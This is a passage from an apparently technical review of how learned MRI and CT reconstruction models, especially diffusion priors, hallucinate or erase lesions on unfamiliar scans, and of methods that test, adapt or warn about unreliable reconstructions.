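An image reconstruction model returns a complete image whether or not the patient resembles the training patients. To see how such models fail, researchers have tested them on diseases, body parts or types of scan that differ from those in the training data, or have changed a tiny part of the measurements.

### How a diffusion model combines its prior with the measurements

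Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, trained an early relative of today's diffusion models on brain scans and used it for image reconstruction. Their software works as follows:

1. It starts from an image of pure noise.
2. The network estimates the direction in which the current image would become more like the training scans.
3. The software simulates the scanner on the current image, compares the result with the patient's measurements, and converts the difference into a correction.
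4. It adds both changes and a little fresh noise, then repeats the process at a lower noise level.

In one line, the update is

x_{t+1} = x_t + η_t [ s(x_t) + Aᴴ(y − Ax_t)/(σ² + γ_t²) ] + √(2η_t) ζ_t,

where s(x_t) is the prior's direction, the fraction is the correction from the measurements, η_t is the step size and ζ_t is the fresh noise. Aᴴ converts measurements back into an image, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The number γ_t shrinks towards zero, so the measurements gain weight as the image becomes clearer. Running the software again with different noise gives another possible image of the same patient.

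This correction leaves the null space untouched, so with a single coil and 256 lines, the prior alone determines 128 lines at an acceleration factor of 2, 192 at 4 and 224 at 8.

The prior can also outweigh noisy measurements, as in the earlier example of an overconfident posterior. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect with a simple bell-curve model. Let r be the variance of an image component among normal scans divided by the variance of its measurement noise. The reconstruction keeps a fraction r/(1 + r) of the patient's deviation from the normal average.

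Suppose a lesion's contrast comes in equal thirds from precisely measured components (r = 9), noisier ones (r = 1) and skipped ones (effectively r = 0). The image shows (0.9 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 47%, of the true contrast. Measuring the skipped third with r = 1 would raise this to 63%. A real diffusion prior can partly infer skipped components from measured ones, but it learned those relationships from the training patients.

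### Tumours that appear or disappear

In an early experiment, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to convert one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1-weighted). The networks learned to match their training distribution, with no raw measurements to correct them. Because the task is image translation, there is no acceleration factor. They used 1,700 slices of synthetic scans, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They trained three kinds of network with 11 shares of tumour images, from 0% to 100%.

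CycleGAN, which is trained on unpaired images, was the most affected network. Its training penalises outputs that don't resemble the target collection, even if they accurately show the patient's anatomy. When tumour images made up a larger share of the target collection, a separate classifier labelled a larger share of the translated test images as containing a tumour. A model trained on healthy target images removed tumours, and one trained only on tumour images added them to healthy brains.

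CycleGAN also has to translate its output back into the original image, but this is a weak safeguard because the network can encode the information required for this in an image that looks different. A network trained on matched pairs to minimize pixel error was the least biased and failed clearly only when its training set contained no tumours. The classifier was right on 80% of test images, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

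Measurements reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Tricard and colleagues trained models on tumour-free brain slices and tested them on FLAIR scans with real tumours. They simulated acquiring only 32 or 64 of 256 k-space lines (acceleration factors of 8 and 4). They made 16 images per slice with each of eight diffusion and related methods, then looked for tumours by subtracting an estimate of the healthy brain. The average AUROC was 78.4%.

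They then repeated the test with "selective anchoring", which fixes the precisely measured components at their measured values and lets the prior determine the rest. This raised the average AUROC to 84.6%. With thresholds set on healthy scans, the share of tumours found rose from 20.2% to 44.1%, so anchoring still missed more than half. Both tests used the same measurements, so the ordinary methods must have weakened or obscured usable evidence of the additional tumours. The researchers used outlined tumours from other patients to decide which components to fix, so the method needed examples of disease.

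### Other body parts and types of scan

Jalal and colleagues found that a brain-trained model can work surprisingly well on other organs. They trained it on 14,539 brain slices and tested it on abdominal and knee scans at several acceleration factors. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(peak brightness²/mean squared error),

in decibels (dB), where a gain of 3 dB halves the squared error. On abdominal scans, their method, a classical wavelet method and one of two end-to-end networks held up well, while the other end-to-end network, VarNet, degraded severely. Knees were the hardest test for every method, but the brain-trained model still did best at acceleration factors of 2 and 4.

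In one knee scan at an acceleration factor of 4, the average of 48 reconstructed images correctly showed a torn meniscus, although the model had not been trained on knee scans. The tear varied little across the 48 images.

The study also gives a theoretical reason for such robustness. If a prior assigns unfamiliar images a tiny probability, the number of extra measurements needed grows with the logarithm of one over that probability. For a probability of one in a million, the logarithm is only about 14, which is then multiplied by a constant. But the theorem assumes randomly mixed measurements, as does the earlier guarantee for posterior sampling. Jalal and colleagues point out that it does not hold in general for the frequency measurements used in MRI, which may contain no information that distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

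In later experiments, reported in *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025), a diffusion model trained on brain images often hallucinated the folds of the brain's surface in knee images at acceleration factors of 4 and 8. These tests simulated a single coil. Jalal and colleagues used data from several coils, which leave less for the prior to fill in, and this may explain much of the difference in results.

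In *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a competing method had a negative average PSNR in most tests on unfamiliar brain scans, meaning that its mean squared error exceeded the square of the peak brightness. The paper's own models, which use small learned filters, beat total variation by about 2 dB on the same scans. *Resolution-Robust 3D MRI Reconstruction with 2D Diffusion Priors* (2024) found that diffusion-based methods are quite sensitive even to changes in voxel size, and that training on scans of many resolutions worked better than sophisticated interpolation.

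### Classical methods also get worse

A drop in quality on unfamiliar scans doesn't by itself show that a learned prior caused it. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared two end-to-end networks (a U-Net and VarNet), an untrained network fitted to each scan, and a classical wavelet method. They did not test a generative prior, and all their experiments used an acceleration factor of 4.

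The researchers tested three kinds of change: from one knee collection to 18 knee scans from another, from knees to brains and back, and from ordinary knee images to the 100, out of 995, that a fifth method had reconstructed least accurately. Each time, all four methods lost a similar amount of SSIM, so the best method on familiar scans usually remained the best on unfamiliar ones. The classical method was affected partly because the researchers had tuned its settings on the original collection. The hard images probably contained more fine detail, which undersampling removes regardless of the reconstruction method.

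Some faults did not show in the average scores. VarNet performed poorly on the second knee collection because of its different resolution, until the researchers adjusted the data by hand. Their comparison includes that adjustment, but a hospital might not know that it was needed. On some brain images, the knee-trained networks also left aliasing that the untrained network removed.

Darestani and colleagues also measured the error around small abnormalities in 22 knee images. VarNet had the smallest error, followed by the U-Net, the untrained network and the wavelet method, the same order as for overall quality. This is evidence against the idea that learned methods generally achieve better average quality by losing small details. However, VarNet and the U-Net had trained on scans from the same knee collection, so the test doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar disease.

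### Smaller models and models trained on faces

If an unfamiliar organ differs from the training organ mainly in its large-scale structure, a model that uses only small neighbourhoods of pixels should transfer better. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Glaszner and Zach, 2025) tested this with five diffusion models that differed mainly in their receptive field, the area of the input that can influence one output pixel. The receptive fields ranged from 49 pixels across to larger than the 320-pixel image. The researchers trained the models on 7,260 knee slices and tested them on fat-suppressed knee scans and brain scans at acceleration factors from 4 to about 15. They also ran a similar test on CT.

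Large models did at most slightly better than smaller ones on familiar scans, and did worse by a wider margin on unfamiliar scans. The larger models added fine false lines to the fat-suppressed knee scans, but the smallest did not. Models trained on 30,000 photographs of celebrity faces did even better on unfamiliar scans, and sometimes beat the knee-trained models on ordinary knee scans.

Because a model of faces contains no information about knees, its success suggests that these methods rely on local edges and textures, which have similar statistics in photographs and scans, and that the measurements supply most of the anatomy. A parameter λ controlled how strongly the software corrected the image towards the measurements. At λ = 1, the software inserted the measured frequencies in full, and at λ = 0 it did not use the measurements. The researchers used λ = 1 except in a separate test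 of this parameter.

That choice is reasonable for their simulated measurements, which had no noise, but real measurements are noisy. Glaszner and Zach also measured average image quality, not whether the reconstructions preserved lesions. A model with a small receptive field can't easily add a whole brain fold to a knee scan, but it could still smooth away a lesion a few pixels wide.

### Tiny changes with large effects

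A nearly invisible change can also make a scan unfamiliar. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, examined six networks for MRI and CT. For Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans at an acceleration factor of about 3, they found such changes that caused errors ranging from plausible false anatomy to obvious distortion. Classical methods handled the same changes well.

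The same network preserved letters and playing-card symbols that the researchers had added to a scan, even with fewer measurements than in training. DAGAN, a brain MRI network working at an acceleration factor of 5, blurred them badly, and a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost them completely. Networks that were very stable against tiny changes tended to lose added details, and vice versa. This fits the trade-off between accuracy and stability that Gottschling and colleagues later analysed. Both DAGAN and the CT network also produced worse images when they received *more* measurements than in training.

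Darestani and colleagues disputed the comparison with classical methods because Antun and colleagues had chosen changes to degrade the networks' images and then applied those changes to the classical methods. When Darestani and colleagues chose changes to degrade the wavelet method's images, those images deteriorated significantly and the U-Net's only mildly. Their test doesn't establish which method is the most stable, because it used ten knee images and no search can guarantee that it has found the worst change for each method.

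Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, showed that such changes can add a chosen false detail, which in their tests was a short white line. They tested a U-Net and VarNet on public knee and brain data. Images made directly from the original and altered measurements were nearly identical, with an average PSNR of 50 to 62 dB between them. The models' reconstructions were less alike, with an average PSNR of 26 to 42 dB. VarNet's brain reconstructions with and without the change still had an average SSIM of 0.98. Standard quality scores could not reliably separate faithful images from those with hallucinations.

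Buğday and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. They selected the changes for their effect, and random noise of the same size may almost never have that pattern. Neither this study nor Antun's tested a diffusion prior, so these effects may be larger or smaller in diffusion-based reconstruction.

### Adapting the model to each scan

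One response to an unfamiliar scan is to adjust the model before it finishes the image. *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model trained on 973 knee scans. The team observed that features for edges and textures are similar across organs, while coarse features in the network's deeper layers are specific to the training organ. Their method therefore changes fewer than 100 numbers, which strengthen or weaken coarse and fine features in different layers.

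To choose these numbers without a full scan, the software divides the patient's measurements into two sets. It reconstructs an image from one set, predicts the other, and adjusts the network to reduce the prediction error. It also uses a statistical estimate of the image error to adjust the balance between the prior and the measurements. The table shows the average PSNR in dB at an acceleration factor of 8.

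| Method | Knees (familiar) | Brains (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing lines set to zero | 19.83 | 23.72 |
| Total variation | 26.04 | 28.14 |
| Untrained network | 29.97 | 31.27 |
| End-to-end network | 31.67 | 32.53 |
| Diffusion model without adaptation | 31.64 | 32.46 |
| Diffusion model with adaptation | 31.76 | 33.65 |

Adaptation gained 1.19 dB on brains, which is about 24% less squared error. It gained 2.06 dB on knees from another centre and 1.60 dB on a collection that combined several changes. On the other centre's scans at an acceleration factor of 4, rebalancing the prior and the measurements gained 2.28 dB by itself, while adjusting the features gained 1.05 dB. Much of the harm therefore came from giving the prior too much weight, and not only from what the prior had learned.

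Every method in the table scored higher on brains than on knees, so the brain scans were easier to reconstruct. The scores show how much adaptation helped, but measuring how much the unfamiliar organ reduced quality would require a comparison with a model trained on brains.

Adaptation could hide the need for a warning, because it reduces the error in predicting withheld measurements, and a large error is a possible sign that the model doesn't suit the patient. The image may improve, but a good fit to the measured lines doesn't show that what the prior added elsewhere is correct. Liu and colleagues' software gives no warning. A hospital could record the prediction error before adaptation, or how much the adjustable numbers changed, but it would have to test whether either one predicts clinically important mistakes.

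A related problem affects methods that force every reconstructed image to match the measurements exactly. *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (2026) applied such a step to knee scans reconstructed with a brain prior. For methods that had matched the measurements only loosely, the step reduced the disagreement between repeated images in the measured components by a factor of 3.5 to 7.9, and SSIM stayed the same or improved, even though the prior was still for the wrong organ. Tricard and colleagues warn that identical values in every image look like certainty even though the measurements are noisy, so selective anchoring adds the known noise back when it tests for a lesion.

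### Hallucination-aware sampling

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* proposes another response, which is to make the prior's steps more cautious. At each step, the method moves a copy of the current image slightly against the proposed change, then runs the network on the copy to get a new proposed change. It applies this new change to the current image. The method does not change the rule for correcting the image towards the measurements.

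The researchers tested the method on photographs, not scans. When they removed a large square from 1,000 pictures of faces, the method raised PSNR from 19.72 to 20.40 dB. Three readers compared its images with the standard method's, with the true picture in view. Most readers preferred the new method for 102 faces and the standard one for 10, and the other 888 were ties. On blurred faces, the PSNR gain was only 0.13 dB.

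For these blurred faces, readers who couldn't see the true picture preferred the new method 7 times and the standard method 6 times. With the true picture, the count was 25 to 4. So readers could spot some false details only by comparing them with the true picture, which a radiologist reading an accelerated scan doesn't have.

The paper states that the method is not a hallucination detector. The method might also make repeated images agree more closely without making them all correct, which would make disagreement between them less useful as a warning. *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (2025) pursues a similar aim in low-field MRI by combining the output of a conditional network with a diffusion model.

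### Simulated measurements and inserted lesions

The MRI reconstruction experiments in this section simulated acceleration by deleting data from a fuller scan or by calculating measurements from a finished image. This provides a true image for comparison, but a scanner that skips lines during the scan may behave differently. For example, Jalal and colleagues note that swapping the sampling direction in software doesn't fully represent a scan acquired in that direction.

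Hidden processing can make simulations too easy. Scanner software may enlarge an image by filling the outer part of k-space with zeros, so a simulation that leaves out those samples loses no information. *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021) applied processing typical of commercial scanners and JPEG storage to raw MRI data, and found that this processing made both classical and learned methods look better than they were. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, studied the related bias that arises when parallel imaging has already filled in some of a dataset's k-space. Oscanoa, Middione and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, point out that simulating or ignoring the signal's phase and the coils' positions has also led to over-optimistic results.

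Inserted details differ from real lesions in ways that limit these tests. A playing-card symbol has sharp edges that spread its signal across k-space, so undersampling always removes part of it. A broad, faint lesion has most of its signal near the centre of k-space, which scanners usually sample fully, but its low contrast makes it easier for a prior to suppress. Real lesions may also displace or alter the tissue around them. A model's success or failure with symbols is therefore weak evidence of how well it will reconstruct tumours.

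Average quality scores can miss the loss of a small lesion. Mai calculated that erasing a 100 mm³ stroke from a brain scan would change PSNR by only about 0.03 dB under a simple error model. A method could improve PSNR by the 1.19 dB reported for adaptation and still erase such a stroke.

Better tests would need raw measurements from patients with confirmed disease, which are scarce. The tumour scans that Tricard and colleagues used show real disease, but the raw measurements had to be simulated. Public collections of raw data contain few confirmed lesions. Mai's review of 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction found no named dataset that pairs raw measurements with acute stroke or bleeding, two of the conditions for which a fast scan would be most useful.

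## Tests of methods that warn of an unreliable reconstruction

Researchers in the earlier experiments had the complete scan, so they could see what a model had erased or invented. A hospital that accelerates a scan has only the partial measurements and the reconstructed image. It can simulate the scanner on that image and compare the result with the measurements, but errors in the null space always pass this check. Warning methods therefore rely on indirect signals, such as disagreement between several reconstructions of the same patient, or measurements that the prior did not predict. Researchers test these methods on simulated accelerations, where they can compare each warning with the actual error.

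### Spread across repeated images

Software can run a diffusion model repeatedly on one patient's measurements and map the variance of the resulting images at each pixel. High variance shows where the images differ. The method works on a single scan and needs no reference data. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* computes such maps from 100 images. *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), a study of newborns scanned inside an intensive care unit, includes an example in which the images differed more where their error was larger.

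For a warning, the spread must also have the right size. Tricard and colleagues searched for tumours by comparing K reconstructed images with an estimate of the healthy brain, using the score

t = ā/(s√(1 + 1/K)),

where ā is the average difference in a small region and s is the standard deviation of that difference across the images. With 16 images and an average difference of 0.03, the score is 2.9 if s is 0.01 but only 1.5 if s is 0.02. Too much spread can therefore hide a tumour, and too little can turn a harmless deviation into an alarm.

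In one scan, a tumour was visible in the average of the 16 images but was missed because its score stayed below the threshold. In another, the images agreed more closely than the measurement noise justified, and a small deviation triggered a false alarm. At a threshold that allowed one false mark per four slices, the eight methods found an average of 38.8% of tumours, or 47.5% with selective anchoring.

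*Measured-Subspace Consistency* measures disagreement among sampled reconstructions separately for the k-space values that the scanner measured and those it skipped. Disagreement about the measured values should not exceed the measurement noise, but with some common sampling methods it does. Part of the variance map from these methods therefore reflects a loose fit to the data instead of missing information.

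*Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) cites evidence that methods with similar image quality can produce very different variance, so the amount of variance doesn't show whether it is correct. Simulation-based calibration can test this. Researchers draw a true image from a known distribution, simulate its measurements and use the method to reconstruct, for example, 19 images from them. They then rank a pixel's true value among its 19 reconstructed values. If the method is well calibrated, all 20 possible ranks are equally common over many repetitions.

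This test covers only the distribution that the true images come from, so a method calibrated on healthy brains may still be overconfident about a brain with a tumour.

### Disagreement between measurement subsets

Another option is to train several networks and compare their images. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, object that networks trained on the same data can fail together on an unfamiliar image. They propose varying the measurements instead. The software reconstructs an image from each of several random subsets of one patient's CT projections, then computes the standard deviation at every pixel. The images should differ more for an unfamiliar patient than for a familiar one, because the prior should fill a familiar patient's gaps correctly whichever projections are missing. The method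 works on a single scan and needs no calibration set.

Kim and Fridovich-Keil trained a network on handwritten zeros, then simulated CT scans of ten images of each digit, using 11, 22 or 33 projection angles. They did not test it on patient scans. With 11 angles, each simulated scan had 242 measurements for 784 pixels. The other nine digits had a higher average standard deviation than zeros, most clearly with 11 angles, where the image depended most on the prior. They also had larger errors.

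These results are averages for each digit, so they don't show how often the method would misjudge a single image. The researchers also simulated ten new sets of measurements per image instead of dividing one set. If a hospital divided the measurements from one scan, each subset would contain fewer measurements than the full scan, and the images reconstructed from the subsets could differ even when the full image is accurate.

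Kim and Fridovich-Keil name two likely failures. The method may flag a familiar image that is noisier than the training images, and it can't detect an unfamiliar feature that doesn't affect the measurements. A strong prior can also hide a feature that does affect them. In the earlier example of an overconfident posterior, repeating the measurement would change the estimated lesion intensity by only about 0.02, although the estimate is wrong by 0.96. The estimate would vary by the same amount for a healthy patient, so disagreement between repeated estimates wouldn't reveal the error.

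### Mismatch between the measurements and the prior

*Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen, 2024) adapted reconstruction error to CT scans with few projections. The method makes a rough image with a classical algorithm, adds noise, and removes the noise with a diffusion model. It then simulates a scan of the resulting image and compares the simulated measurements with the patient's. This comparison worked as a detector only if the patient's measurements also guided the diffusion model. But the guidance sometimes helped the model reproduce unfamiliar images well, so the detector missed them.

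Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, estimate the KL divergence between two image distributions from partial measurements. If p is the distribution of the patients being scanned and q that of the training images, then for noise-free measurements

KL(p‖q) = ∫ E‖W(∇log p_σ − ∇log q_σ)‖² σ dσ.

Each gradient comes from a diffusion model trained on one of the two distributions, and the software evaluates both gradients on the available measurements at many noise levels σ. The matrix W gives more weight to the components that scans measure less often.

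The MRI test used measurements from brain scans to compare a model trained on brains with models trained on knees and prostates. At an acceleration factor of 4, the divergence estimates closely followed those from complete images. In a test on photographs, the estimated divergence was 2.10 from 20 partial images and 1.97 from the complete images. Adding noise or using more images changed the estimate little.

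This method needs a batch of scans and a second diffusion model trained on images like those of the new patients. A hospital seeing an unfamiliar disease for the first time would have neither. The estimate is an average, so one unusual patient in a batch could have little effect on it. The theorem also assumes that the scans together cover all of k-space, which is untrue if the scanner always skips the same lines. The method is therefore better suited to comparing patient populations than to warning about one patient.

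*Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* describes a test that judges a single scan:

1. The software creates two noisier versions of the measurements y by drawing random noise w with the same distribution as the scanner's noise and computing

   y⁺ = y + cw and y⁻ = y − w/c, with c = √(α/(1 − α)).

The software randomly splits the scan into two versions, whose errors are independent if the noise follows a bell curve. A diffusion model then produces several images from each version. The software measures the LPIPS distance between the two groups of images, averages it over several random splits, and flags the scan if the average exceeds the 95th percentile for a set of familiar reference scans.

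In the MRI experiment, α was 0.25, so the noise had twice its original standard deviation in y⁻ and 1.15 times in y⁺. The two groups of images should look similar if the prior suits the patient, but otherwise the model tends to add different false details to each. The researchers also tried a second score, calculated by simulating the scanner on the images from y⁻ and comparing the result with y⁺. Unlike the first score, which compares the images directly, this one can't respond to null-space content.

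The researchers used a model trained on brain scans, set the thresholds on 50 brain scans, and tested 50 other brain scans and 50 knee scans with one simulated coil.

| Score | Acceleration factor | Knee scans caught | Brain scans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between images | 4 | 100% | 4% |
| Distance between images | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Distance from measurements | 4 | 94% | 6% |
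| Distance from measurements | 8 | 96% | 4% |

A perfect result on only 50 knee scans is compatible with a true detection rate of about 94%. The task was also easy, because the model had mainly learned the folds of the brain's surface, which knees lack. A harder test used blurred images and a model trained on photographs of faces, and the method had to flag painted faces as unfamiliar. It flagged 87% of them with mild blur but only 60% with heavy blur. At the highest level of blur, it missed one painting that it had flagged at the two lower levels. The study did not test brain scans with lesions, which would be closer to the clinical problem.

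Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *KLIP*, tried to locate an unfamiliar feature within a single scan. Their score estimates the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior by adding up how strongly the measurements push the image away from what the prior alone would produce. For one image component with a bell-curve prior, the divergence is

½ · r/(1 + r) · z² + constant,

where r is the component's normal variance divided by its noise variance, and z is how far the measurement lies from the prior's prediction, in standard deviations. The same surprise therefore counts less if the scanner measured that component poorly, and components that it skipped add nothing.

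The researchers trained diffusion models on abdominal CT scans of people with healthy livers and tested them on 100 slices, with and without small synthetic features, using 24 projection angles. The divergence over the whole image did not separate slices with a small added star from the originals. Dividing the image into blocks separated the affected blocks much better, and restricting the calculation to part of the denoising process could improve this further. They also added realistic synthetic liver tumours. They tested whether the score could locate a feature using only slices that contained one, so this test doesn't measure how often the method would mark something in a healthy patient.

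### Learned error maps and conformal calibration

A network can also learn where errors usually occur. Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, added two networks to VarNet, the end-to-end image reconstruction network from the earlier robustness tests. Both take VarNet's finished image as input. One predicts a lower limit for each pixel's true value and the other predicts an upper limit. The distance between the limits serves as the error map. In use, the method assesses a single scan.

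The two networks learn by quantile regression. For a quantile τ, a prediction q and a true value y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.95, the loss for predicting too low is 19 times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount. The average loss is therefore smallest when the truth exceeds the prediction 5% of the time.

Limits learned in this way are often too narrow on new scans. Conformal calibration corrects them using scans that were not in the network's training data and whose true values are known. In the simplest version, with one value per scan, the software calculates how much it must stretch each interval to include the true value. With 99 calibration scans and a target of 90%, it sorts the 99 stretching factors and applies the 90th smallest to every future scan.

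The guarantee requires the new scan to be exchangeable with the calibration scans, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scans is equally probable. The new scan's stretching factor is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the interval includes the truth with at least 90% probability. This holds even for a poor network, although its intervals will need to be wide.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues applied one factor to all pixels. They chose the smallest factor that kept the average share of true pixel values outside the limits below a target, α, with a safety margin for the finite number of calibration scans. For brain scans, the factor rose from 1.31 at 2-fold acceleration to 1.87 at 10-fold acceleration. They set α at 90%, which by their definition would guarantee only 10% coverage. They may have meant 90% coverage, so it is unclear what coverage their intervals guarantee.

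The maps can still be useful for comparing areas of an image. On 558 brain scans, the correlation between interval width and actual error was 0.82 at an acceleration factor of 2 and between 0.90 and 0.92 at factors of 4 to 10. For knees it was about 0.8. A simpler network that directly predicted the size of the error reached 0.69 on brains and 0.24 on knees. The researchers blurred the interval-width and error maps before comparing them. Without blurring, the correlation on brains fell to 0.39, so the interval widths identify unreliable areas much better than unreliable pixels.

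To test the method on unfamiliar content, they inserted a bright artificial lesion into brain images at an acceleration factor of 6. The predicted uncertainty rose markedly around it. The uncertainty map also highlighted several real lesions, but uncertainty stayed low at a torn meniscus that VarNet had reconstructed accurately. This is correct for a map of errors, but it means the map can't serve as a general detector of disease.

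The artificial lesion was easy to see, so this test does not cover lesions that VarNet has erased. The two added networks receive only the finished image, so if a patient with a tumour and a healthy person yield the same image, the networks must give both the same error map. Giannakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unreliable when VarNet is confidently wrong.

### When the conformal guarantee fails

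Scans from a new scanner or of patients with a rare disease may not be exchangeable with the calibration scans. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and calibration gives exactly 90% coverage. If the errors double at another hospital while the predicted intervals stay the same, coverage falls to about 59%. Detecting this drop requires complete scans from that hospital. Kim and Fridovich-Keil therefore argue that conformal methods are of limited use when an unfamiliar kind of patient first appears.

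Giannakopoulos and colleagues repeated their calibration with half of the calibration scans and again with a quarter, and the stretching factor changed by less than 3%. This suggests that they had enough scans. But all the scans came from the same collection, so the result is little evidence of how well the factor would work at another hospital.

A conformal guarantee can hold even when the intervals are wrong throughout a lesion, because it applies to an average. A 320 × 320 image has 102,400 pixels, so if the intervals are wrong at every pixel of a 100-pixel lesion, the image's coverage falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. Like the guarantee for posterior sampling, a conformal guarantee can also hold on average across all patients but fail for everyone with a rare disease.

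Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, use conformal calibration to measure how much a method hallucinates. Their Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric converts images into wavelet or shearlet coefficients, which describe local edges and textures at different scales. Calibration determines a normal error range R for each coefficient. The score for a coefficient is

min{max(|a − b| − R, 0), θ},

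where a is its value in the reconstructed image, b is its true value, and θ limits the influence of any one coefficient. Because the formula contains b, CHEM needs the true image. It can help a developer choose between methods, but it can't flag a patient's scan.

Li and colleagues tested CHEM on galaxy images and photographs. One of the networks that sharpened galaxy images, a U-Net trained to minimize squared error, added distinct false textures, which CHEM located. The researchers also found that methods with similar accuracy can have different levels of hallucination.

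CHEM can miss a hallucination that is common in the calibration set. For example, a method might add a false detail of size 1 in 5% of images and otherwise make errors below 0.1. If the normal range of errors has the same width for every image, it must extend to 1 to cover 99% of cases, the level used in the galaxy experiments. The false detail then falls within that range and scores zero. The coverage guarantee also assumes that the calibration and test images are independent draws from one distribution, so a score measured on familiar scans may not apply to unfamiliar patients.

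### Audits against reference images

Scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), the Hallucination Index and the HalluGen test set also assess a method before use. They compare the method's images with references that a hospital doesn't have for an accelerated scan, so they don't warn about an individual patient. The references can also be wrong. Mai found that 69 of 263 studies used only a fully sampled scan as the reference, which is valid only if the patient did not move.

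Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, developed sFRC to find small false details that hardly affect an average over the whole image. The software compares matching patches of the reconstructed image and the reference. For each ring q of spatial frequencies, it calculates

FRC(q) = Σ f₁f₂*/√(Σ|f₁|² Σ|f₂|²),

where f₁ and f₂ are the Fourier coefficients of the two patches, the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring. The value is 1 if the patches match perfectly at those frequencies. It usually falls towards fine detail, where noise dominates. The software finds the frequency at which the correlation drops below a set level and flags the patch if this happens too early. Developers set the cut-off with examples of known hallucinations.

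In a CT test, two GANs increased image resolution fourfold, and software flagged patches where the result might be unreliable. The first GAN was trained on smooth images. The software flagged 3.7% of its 12,032 patches when the test images were also smooth and 6.5% when they came from an unfamiliar, sharper setting. In one flagged patch, the GAN had turned fat into air, which a radiologist could mistake for a serious finding. The second GAN had a better PSNR on the sharp images (36.1 dB against 33.7 dB), but the software flagged more of its patches (7.5%). Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms. All the test images came from one patient, as did the five images used to set the cut-off for flagging.

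The MRI test used the U-Net and children's brain scans from the study by Bhadra and colleagues. Kc and colleagues set the cut-off on one image using null-space hallucination maps and tested it on four others. They also calculated the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The Hallucination Index, which Matthew Tivnan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this distance to compare reconstructed images with a reference free of hallucinations. In the table, lower values should be better in both columns.

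| Image | Patches flagged by sFRC | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements | 1.0% | 0.264 |
| Half the measurements, rest set to zero | 11.2% | 0.240 |
| A third, rest set to zero | 30.6% | 0.233 |
| A third, U-Net | 21.9% | 0.230 |
| A third, total variation | 21.4% | 0.223 |

The Hellinger distance improved as the researchers removed measurements, while sFRC flagged more patches. The index therefore didn't reflect obvious damage in this test, but the differences in distance were small compared with the variation among the four images, so they don't prove that it generally gives better scores to incomplete data. According to Li and colleagues, the index also assumes that both distributions are roughly multivariate normal.

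Both sFRC and the null-space maps missed an area where the brain's folds and grey matter looked abnormal. sFRC also missed a distortion near the third ventricle in one of the total-variation images. In the CT test, it failed to flag some false details in one slice but caught them in neighbouring slices, so it works better on a stack of images than on a single one.

An audit also needs examples in which the location of the false content is known. Expert labels may be unreliable. When two experts marked hallucinations in 50 images for *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), their agreement had a kappa of only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore used a diffusion model to create false details on purpose. The software starts from brain MRI degraded to resemble a scan from a weaker magnet, then pushes selected patches away from the truth. Some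 of the false details contradict the measurements, while others are consistent with them.

The test set contains 4,350 images: one ordinary image and one of each false kind for each of 1,450 brain slices. The researchers used it to test common quality scores and their own score, SHAFE, which compares features of an image with those of the reference and gives extra weight to the patches that differ most. They also tested the scores on 300 real outputs of three other networks, with hallucinations labelled by hand. The table gives AUROCs for detecting images with hallucinations.

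| Score | Contradicts the measurements | Fits the measurements | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 59% | 51% | 58% |
| SSIM | 52% | 40% | 53% |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 79% | 21% | 57% |
| LPIPS | 51% | 50% | 42% |
| SHAFE, medical encoder | 81% | 75% | 70% |
| SHAFE, general encoder | 76% | 74% | 79% |

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS performed close to chance on most of these tasks, even with the true image available. Multi-scale SSIM, which compares images at several resolutions, detected contradictions fairly well, but when false details fitted the measurements, it usually gave the hallucinated image a higher score than the ordinary one. The results on real outputs are less certain because they depend on hand labels, on which experts may disagree.

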